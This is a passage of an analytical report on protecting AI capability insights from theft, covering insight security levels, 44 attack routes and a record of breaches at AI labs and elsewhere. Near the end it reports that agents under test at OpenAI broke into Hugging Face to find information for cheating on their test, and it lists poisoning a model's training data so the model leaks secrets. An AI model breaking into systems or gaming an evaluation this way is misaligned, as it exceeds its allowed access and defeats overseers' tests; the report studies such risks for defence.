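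Bostrom's account of the race complicates the critics' case. If close competition pushes developers to drop any safety measure that reduces performance, they will most readily adopt one that improves the product. On this account, so many developers use human feedback partly because it is commercially useful. If its inventors had kept it secret, they would have denied rivals both a better product and a way to control their models' behavior.

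Interpretability, the study of which internal calculations produce a model's behaviour, raises a similar dispute. Researchers publish it so that others can check models for hidden faults, but an engineer who learns why a model fails at something may also learn how to build one that doesn't. Soares had the same worry about alignment theory. The record so far gives this worry little support. Gundlach and colleagues credit none of the gains they studied to interpretability, though they stopped at 2023 and covered only training efficiency. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. A laboratory that followed him could publish a tool for detecting deception in a model and withhold a result from the same project on how to redesign the model to learn faster.

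## Why an idea is harder to guard than a model

A laboratory that withholds a finding still has to stop other people from getting it. The fullest study of how it might do so is by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (July 2026), who ask what protection a developer would need to keep a given capability insight from a given class of attacker. Their work extends *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) asked the same question about the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

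The 2024 study concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect. A model's design is much smaller, so a thief can send it over a network or an engineer can memorize it. Many more people also need to know the design than need access to the weights, because nobody can improve a training method without knowing what it is. Staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights if the developer puts them behind an interface that returns only answers.

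An idea takes up far less data than a model's weights. RAND estimated that the weights of a frontier model took up terabytes. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, about 500 million times the size of a 2,000-character paragraph describing an idea. One of the stronger protections for weights is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take eleven and a half days, and somebody would probably notice, but the paragraph would get out in two thousandths of a second.

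### What makes an insight hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size, who needs access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it. Suppose two insights were still secret: attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to compare the words in a passage) and a company's complete pipeline for preparing data and training a large model.

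| Property | Attention | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences or lines of code | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Everybody who designs or trains the models | Several teams, each working mainly on its own part |
| Medium | Memory, conversation, slides, code | Code, settings and internal documents, plus the staff's experience |
| Observability | Partial, from a model's results and speed | Very low for most steps |
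| Transferability | High: it works for text, images and sound | Lower: the company built it around its own chips and data |
| Shelf life | Long: developers still use it nine years after publication | Shorter, as chips and methods change |

The pipeline's size gives it some protection. A thief would have to copy a lot of code and then get it running on different machines, and an employee who left might remember only one part. The attention mechanism has no such protection, although it is worth far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought an idea as compact as attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

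A single insight can also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a code repository, a design document and the memories of the people who wrote it, so an attacker can steal the code or the document, or get somebody to talk. The team therefore did not try to match protections to types of insight.

### Where the ratings come from

With help from 20 experts, the team adapted the 2024 study's list of attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker could reach the secret. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched academic, commercial and government literature for relevant cases.

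Experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers of a given strength could use each route and whether defenders could counter it. The team combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong, and adjusted them. The participants commented on the draft, as did attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

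A score made from yes-or-no answers mostly measures how widely the experts agreed. If 16 of 20 experts think an amateur could trick an employee into revealing a secret, the score will be high even if all 16 expect most attempts to fail. Readers cannot check how close the votes were, because the full scores are missing from the appendix that should contain them.

The panel was also better at judging security than research. It included four security engineers, four heads of security, three hardware specialists and three specialists in human intelligence (getting secrets from people), but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Twenty such people can compile a useful list of routes, since a single documented case shows that a route exists, but they can't establish how often each route works. A panel with one AI researcher is also a weak guide to how much a security rule would slow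 research.

RAND's 2024 study drew on a somewhat broader group of 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It also defined its scores more precisely, as the rough likelihood that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about spying, physical break-ins and the use of human sources. These last three routes matter most for stealing insights, so the scores for insights are probably less reliable than those for weights.

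### Forty-four routes

The 44 routes fall into nine classes. Four classes, with ten routes between them, cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and getting round that system through a badly configured server or a forgotten copy. Another nine routes involve surveillance or access to networks, and nine more involve physical access, from a stolen laptop to an armed raid. Seven use human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and seduction, and four go through suppliers.

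The remaining five are specific to AI. One of them can start without an attacker. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reproduce part of a secret method for an employee who is not allowed to see it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of the routes from the work on weights and added six. An outsider can draw an employee into revealing secrets in conversation, learn them from a former employee, watch or listen from outside the building, hide a recording device inside it, or read a screen over somebody's shoulder. In the sixth route, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later passes secrets to a place the attacker can reach. A glimpse of a whiteboard might be enough to steal an idea, but it would rarely help somebody steal terabytes of weights.

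The experts rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These included tricking staff, learning from former employees, and exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and outside software that had been tampered with. All of them succeed mainly because the defender makes a mistake. A former employee already has the knowledge and may not realise that any of it is proprietary. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and over dinner, and may not know which details their employer considers secret, so an outsider may learn those details by asking a friendly technical question.

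Other human routes are much more expensive. Training a spy to win a research job takes money and patience that an amateur does not have. An amateur who learned a secret training method would usually lack the chips to use it, but could sell it to somebody who had them. The high scores for weak attackers are therefore stronger evidence that secrets leak easily than that amateurs will use them to build dangerous systems.

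### Five levels of protection

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to five classes of attacker that RAND defined in 2024. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Private test systems, attack detection on computers and networks |
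| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, travel limits |
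| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work |

RAND put insiders in the third class with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a criminal group, but they already have access.

Researchers would hardly notice ISL1. At ISL2, managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them, and the company controls the phones and browser extensions that staff use for work. Staff are not allowed to send sensitive results by text message or personal email. The company must also review any plan to train a model on documents that contain its insights, in case the model later reveals them to customers.

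At ISL3, staff label documents by sensitivity, lock away their notes and never leave research on a whiteboard. They can't use their own laptops or ordinary USB drives, and software monitors what they open and copy for unusual patterns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare these measures to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

At ISL4, the systems that run the most sensitive work have no internet connection, and the buildings have no Wi-Fi. Researchers leave their phones outside secure areas and are searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel and can work remotely only from a few approved places. The most trusted must also disclose any relationship that could expose them to pressure. Mandatory holidays force somebody else to take over their duties, which gives the company a chance to discover misuse. The company also gives out slightly different versions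 of a secret recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The framework introduces review of papers and blog posts only at this level, although a closed publication norm would need it from the start.

At ISL5, researchers may not discuss the protected work outside approved rooms, even in private conversation, and they may have to live on or beside the site. Only people cleared by a single country may access certain insights, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies employ. Staff can't relax the rules even to repair a broken system. Even with these measures, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas they expect each lower level to work against the attackers it is meant to stop.

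The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but argued about the higher levels. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing rooms and shielding them against radio signals was worth the money, while people from the intelligence services mostly considered these measures essential against a state. The experts also disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the lost productivity, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would disrupt work.

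### Compartments and research

The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups they need. This reduces how many people can leak a secret and how much any one person can leak.

The number of people who know a secret can greatly affect the chance that it leaks. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is about 63 per cent for 200 people and just under 10 per cent for 20. Real leak rates are unknown and vary from person to person, but telling fewer people will usually lower a company's risk at least somewhat.

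Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

If the recipe has no protection, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, she reads it in the training team's repository, which any employee can open after logging in. At ISL2, she has no access to the repository, so she asks her manager, and the head of the training team sends her a summary that answers only her question.

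At ISL3 the two teams are separate compartments with codenames. A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4 two people must approve the request, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr Chen as its recipient. At ISL5 she does not know who is on the training team. Her request goes through administrators without clearance to see technical content, and two people carry the answer over on a storage device.

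An attacker who broke into the data team's computers at ISL5 would learn nothing about the recipe beyond that summary. They would need a separate operation against the training team, so the effort needed to steal everything rises with the number of compartments.

Dr Chen gets an answer each time, but she knows exactly what to ask, and researchers often don't. The full recipe might have shown her that the saving came from a step her own team was about to remove. Someone who didn't know her plans could easily leave that out of a summary. She also can't check the summary or ask a quick follow-up question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is especially hard in AI research, where one person often has to combine ideas from several areas. This is probably a real problem, because Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements can gain much less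 in combination than their separate results suggest. Two teams that couldn't see each other's work might both report a good result and only discover later how much the gains overlapped.

Compartments also protect a large pipeline better than a compact idea. A company can divide a pipeline among ten teams so that no single employee could reproduce it. With an idea like the attention mechanism, compartments can reduce the number of people who know it, but everyone who trains the models has to understand it, and anyone who understands it can give away the whole idea.

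### Two sets of levels and current practice

The levels for weights rely on keeping the file in one place. From the second level up, a developer stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, which removes many routes to theft. At the third level, the developer gives fewer people access and lets them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At the fourth, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit its output. RAND planned these protections for five settings, including training, research and public use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped that division because insights are present in all five. They still expect developers to secure their weights to a suitable level first, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely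 to target the weights.

Developers also designed their early safety policies around models. In 2024, RAND cited policies from Anthropic and OpenAI that tied safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks, but noted that such policies did not yet include concrete security plans. This approach suits weights because a developer can test a model and then decide how closely to guard the file. Developers have no comparable test for an insight, which researchers may find in a small experiment and discuss widely long before anyone trains the model that shows its value.

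How well companies protect their insights today is mostly guesswork. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts but did not inspect any company's systems. They suggest that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures in the lower levels. In the story of Dr Chen they label ISL1 "current best practice," but elsewhere they also describe ISL2 as industry best practice. The difference matters because at ISL1 one stolen password could expose the methods of every team in the company.

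Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights to keep secret, and they do not measure the harm a theft would cause. They also do not rank the measures within a level or claim that their list of routes is complete. A company can use their framework to learn roughly what it would take to keep an insight from a criminal group or a foreign state. The framework does not give the number of months the insight would stay secret, which the second premise requires.

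Timing is also a problem at the higher levels. A company may need years to construct ISL5 buildings, arrange clearances and set up separate suppliers, perhaps with government help, while some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might ever need this protection to start planning now, which means spending the money before knowing whether they will discover anything worth protecting.

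## The security record of AI developers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on experts' opinions to decide which routes a thief could use. Known thefts and break-ins at AI companies help check those opinions by showing which routes people have actually taken and what they got. The public record since 2023 includes a leak of model weights, a criminal conviction, a pending prosecution, and several intrusions and lawsuits.

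### Leaked weights and unauthorised users

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023. It published a paper on how it had trained the models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Meta had already sent copies to many people outside the company, so nobody needed to break into Meta to get them.

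The leak let the public run the model, but other developers learned little from it because Meta's paper had already described the design and training. Meta had no way to recall the leaked copies.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners without giving them the weights. According to press reports, people outside that group gained access to the model in 2026. Anthropic could cut these users off, and they could not see how it had trained the model. But they could immediately use the model to find software flaws. They could also save its answers and train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation.

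### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's staff were discussing GPT-4 where every employee could read it, in the same year the company refused to tell the public how it had built the model.

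Digital Trends reported that OpenAI believed the hacker was a single person with no ties to a foreign power, and did not regard the intrusion as a threat to national security. Outsiders could not check this assessment, and did not know about the intrusion until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The break-in gave weight to a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee. In 2023 he had written an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab," about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the break-in. OpenAI later dismissed him, and a spokesperson said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. The 2023 break-in is not evidence that China had infiltrated the company.

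In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, gained access to OpenAI's "monorepo," a single store that holds most of the company's code. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they took over an employee's ChatGPT account and used it to reach the code. A Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), says they read some of the files and submitted one proposed change to prove what they could do. They stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

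Accounts differ on how much was at risk. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets," according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's review found that private code had been read only to a limited extent. The company told Reuters that the repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

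Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between what the researchers opened, which OpenAI's review covers, and what they could have opened. A thief with the same access would have had no reason to stop after a few files. OpenAI did not learn of the problem until Hacktron reported it, and then released a fix within 14 hours.

In late October of that year, Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, said that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves), which got in through outside business software within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information on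 salaries and job offers. Cathedral also said that employees discussed sensitive details of models in some of the Slack channels.

Anthropic said the breach affected a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had obtained contact information and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything Cathedral had done.

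Anthropic and Cathedral agree that Cathedral reached business data. In the statements that Reuters and TechRadar quote, Anthropic does not address the claim about model details. Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US military and government, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

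### Employees

Linwei Ding's case is the most firmly established theft of AI know-how. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began moving confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 500, containing proprietary information about Google's AI supercomputing infrastructure. In June 2022, the head of a Beijing technology company offered him more than $14,000 a month to become an executive. In 2023 he started his own company and pitched it to investors in Beijing. In his marketing material, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to the charges described in CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

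Google first noticed the copying in December 2023, 19 months after it began. Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

Those 19 months matter for the second premise because, on the RAND figures, keeping even a tenfold insight secret would delay large companies by only about 10 months. An employee who copied such a method in May 2022 could have used or sold it for its whole useful life before Google discovered the theft. Ding's files probably stayed useful longer because they covered how to build and run a large computing system. They were also harder to use, because a buyer would have needed to adapt them to different chips.

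A second insider case, at OpenAI, is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered proprietary research, technical progress and product plans. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He has pleaded not guilty.

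OpenAI determined that somebody had installed the recorder about two days before staff found it. Prosecutors say security camera footage shows Alfozan returning to the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

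CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that in October, prosecutors further alleged that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. On 23 November they told the court that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations recorded throughout September, and that many of these included discussions of "what may be trade secrets." According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they also found a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. If the dates are right, someone was recording well before the device that OpenAI found was installed, so the company's quick discovery of that device is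 weak evidence of how long the recording lasted.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign state. A few days later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

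The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Whoever planted the recorder used one of the six attack routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had added to the list for model weights. The case supports the members of their panel from intelligence, who wanted rooms protected against eavesdropping. However, searches and limits on entry would have been more useful than soundproofing, which would not have stopped a recorder inside the room.

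### Lawsuits over staff who move

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Lawyers told Schliep (2026) that companies have turned to trade-secret suits because they are competing fiercely for engineers and have few other intellectual property protections for AI. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying files about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI.

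In a much larger suit, Apple claims that OpenAI took at least 481 trade secrets through job candidates and people it hired from Apple, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Apple also says that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies the allegations and has countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its trade secrets and of using unfair employment agreements to keep staff from leaving. The secrets Apple lists concern devices, manufacturing, suppliers and costs, and would not help anyone train a more capable model.

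A lawsuit can still give a capability insight some protection. OpenAI has voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed Apple secrets while the case continues, and a court could order a rival laboratory not to use a stolen training method. But a judge can't make an engineer forget the method, and would struggle to tell whether a new model relied on it. Such an order would also have little effect on a foreign government.

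### Warnings inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

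The monorepo was one of their main complaints. Anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed its internal tools for security. Employees often modified these tools, including the isolated systems in which researchers test new models, and nobody consistently checked the changes.

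Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI answered that it is among the world's most heavily targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job," and that it now reviews internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they had found and fixed some serious problems, according to 第一财经.

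Five anonymous sources may not be typical of a large workforce, and people who think their employer ignored them have reason to remember the worst. But OpenAI has not denied that it used a monorepo, and Hacktron's intrusion supports the sources' complaint about it. For years, OpenAI's code appears to have had roughly the protection of ISL1, without the need-to-know sharing that ISL2 requires, though the company restricted access to some of its most sensitive work more tightly. Hacktron could therefore reach many teams' code through one employee's account.

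OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open internal research culture because it attracts staff and helps them develop ideas. Tighter controls would reduce these benefits and slow the companies down.

### What the outsiders got

The cases differ a good deal in what outsiders reached and in how good the evidence is.

| Case | Weights | Code | Capability insights | Business data | Evidence |
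|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | No | No, Meta had published them | No | The files are public |
| OpenAI's messaging, 2023 | No sign | No sign | Some details of GPT-4 | Unknown | Press reports and OpenAI's account |
| Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | No sign | Unknown | Yes, on computing infrastructure | Unknown | Jury verdict |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model only | No sign | No sign | No sign | Press reports |
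| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | No | Some | Possibly | No sign | Both sides confirm entry but differ on its extent |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | No sign | No sign | Possibly | Allegedly | Prosecutors' claims, before trial |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | Cathedral claims so | Yes | Both sides confirm the business data |
| Apple's suit against OpenAI, 2026 | No | No | No, hardware secrets | Allegedly | Apple's claims, which OpenAI denies |

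In five of the eight cases, outsiders obtained or may have obtained capability insights. They obtained weights only in the LLaMA case, after Meta had sent copies to researchers elsewhere. This fits RAND's view that ideas are harder to guard than models. The five cases involved two chat services, copied documents, a code repository and a meeting room. Researchers have to share ideas through channels like these to work together.

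The evidence that anyone benefited is much weaker. Ding was convicted of theft, and his pitch to investors suggests that he planned to use what he took, but nobody has shown that it produced a competitive AI system. Hacktron wanted a bounty. It is not known what the 2023 hacker did with the details of GPT-4. A company may lose a secret without a rival learning enough to train a better model.

Companies' statements after a breach are also a poor guide to whether they have lost insights. After finding the recorder, OpenAI said it had no sign of lost weights, source code or customer data, and Anthropic ruled out the loss of source code and weights after Cathedral's intrusion. Both statements could be true even if an outsider had heard or read a full description of an unpublished training method. Companies can check the access logs for a file, but they have no equivalent for a conversation and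 may not be able to reconstruct what people said in a room over several weeks.

Only the LLaMA leak is known to have made the material public. In the other cases, it went to one person, a small company or perhaps a foreign contact. Leaks that limited still keep a method from thousands of less capable groups, which is reassuring if those groups are the main concern. They are more worrying if the goal is to keep the method from every rival, because one capable rival may be enough to defeat that goal.

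### Missing cases

The absence of a confirmed theft by a state's hackers from this record is weak evidence that none has happened, because thefts that nobody noticed cannot appear in it. The two companies that broke in through bug bounty programmes both reported what they had done, and one published a detailed account, whereas intelligence services try to keep their break-ins secret. Developers can also be slow to detect theft. Google took 19 months to notice an employee who was copying hundreds of files.

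Leaks of insights are especially likely to go undetected. If a rival released a stolen model, its owner might recognise it by comparing the weights or the answers. But a rival using the same training method could say that its engineers had found it themselves, and that might be true. Victims also keep breaches quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. The known cases are therefore a minimum count, and they can't be used to estimate how likely a given secret is to leak in a year.

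Nearly all of the cases concern American companies, perhaps because security failures there are more likely to become public. American courts publish charges and filings, American companies invite outsiders to attack their systems, and reporters can find former employees willing to talk. A similar theft at a Chinese developer might never be disclosed, so the record cannot show whether American companies are less secure than Chinese ones, or whether more secrets leak from the United States to China than the reverse.

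### Cheaper break-ins

The older cases may also understate the present risk, because AI has made intrusion cheaper. Hacktron went from finding a flaw to reaching OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours, with only a few hours of human work, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. A new Claude model produced a working attack within hours, after an earlier one had struggled to do so. Hacktron's wider campaign, which included Slack, Zoom and Meta, took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. Hacktron knew of only one target, Shopify, that had detected the activity.

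The $3,000 excludes the researchers' pay and depends on skills they already had, but it is still less than a third of the $10,000 that RAND allows for an operation by a single opportunistic professional, the attacker that ISL2 should stop. The same budget now buys a stronger attack than it did when RAND set these figures. A company that chose its protections based on those budgets would need to revise the protections as models improve.

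Agents also help intruders use what they find. Reuters notes that the size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred attackers, but an agent can sift through that much code. This weakens the protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw in a large training pipeline, at least against a thief who can copy all of it.

Some intrusions no longer need a human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped it on their side.

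Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI said that the recorder case showed how AI can help against sophisticated threats. It also reportedly gives news stories about its internal affairs to a special version of ChatGPT that has access to staff messages and documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system looks for files or channels containing the leaked information and lists who could have seen them. This may help OpenAI find an employee who talks to reporters, but the search starts from a published article, and a thief who sells a training method to a rival has no reason to publish one.

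## What breaches and kept secrets in other fields show

Intelligence agencies, government departments and security firms have far more practice than AI companies at keeping secrets from foreign states. If they usually fail, AI companies can hardly expect to do better. Estimating how often they fail (the base rate) requires counting the secrets they kept, which are much harder to find than the thefts.

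### Losses by organisations that guard secrets

| Case | What outsiders took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009–2010 | Intellectual property from Google, one of over two dozen targets | Google announced it in January 2010 |
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015 | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | The agency noticed in April 2015, months after the copying |
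| National Security Agency (NSA), 2016–2017 | Working tools for breaking into common software | A group called the Shadow Brokers published them |
| CIA "Vault 7", 2016 | At least 180 gigabytes, including hacking tools | WikiLeaks announced it about a year later |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Access to the networks of its customers | FireEye, a customer, noticed |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Email from 22 organisations | The US State Department, a customer, noticed |
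| F5, 2025 | Source code and notes on unpublished flaws | F5 learned of it after long-term access |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025 | Eight components of hacking tools | Its former general manager pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

The theft from Microsoft began with a signing key, a small string of data that Microsoft's systems use to verify a user's identity. Hackers whom investigators link to China obtained the key, and a second flaw let them use it to open essentially any mailbox on one of Microsoft's main email services, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They got into the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had meant to retire the key two years earlier. State Department staff detected the intrusion using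 a type of log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

The board, a US government panel, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, but nine months later they still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. Security researchers link the same group to Operation Aurora and to a 2011 theft from RSA, a security firm whose login codes protected tens of millions of users. A company targeted by such a group has to keep it out for years.

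The CIA had weaker controls on its hacking tools than on its ordinary office network. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The estimate is that wide because nobody was monitoring what users did on the network that held the tools. Staff shared administrator passwords, and managers had not divided most of the sensitive tools into compartments. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security." OpenAI employees later made a similar complaint about their own company. The task force added that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the employee had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

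Hackers whom US officials linked to China stole security clearance forms from the Office of Personnel Management. The forms described applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to bribe or blackmail for more secrets. Congressional investigators concluded in 2016 that basic security measures could have delayed the theft and perhaps prevented it.

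The stolen NSA tools caused the most visible harm. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. British hospitals canceled appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it. Because the Shadow Brokers put the tools online, people who could never have broken into the NSA could use them, and the theft did as much damage as deliberate publication could have.

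Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 customers installed them. It then spied on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered this while investigating the theft of its own tools. FireEye's products business later became part of Trellix, which confirmed in 2026 that intruders had accessed part of its source code (The Hacker News, *Trellix Confirms Source Code Breach With Unauthorized Repository Access*, 2026). That year another security company, CrowdSec, said somebody had used an access token to copy about 170 private code repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories*, 2026).

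The theft from F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic, resembles the theft of a capability insight more closely than most of these cases do. F5 said that state-backed hackers had "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems, according to Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025). They took internal notes on flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. A skilled attacker can learn where to strike from even a short note of this kind. The US cybersecurity agency said the theft gave the hackers a technical advantage and ordered civilian federal agencies to install F5's updates within a week, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). Independent reviewers found no sign that the hackers had altered F5's code or reached its customer databases, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *F5 Security Incident*.

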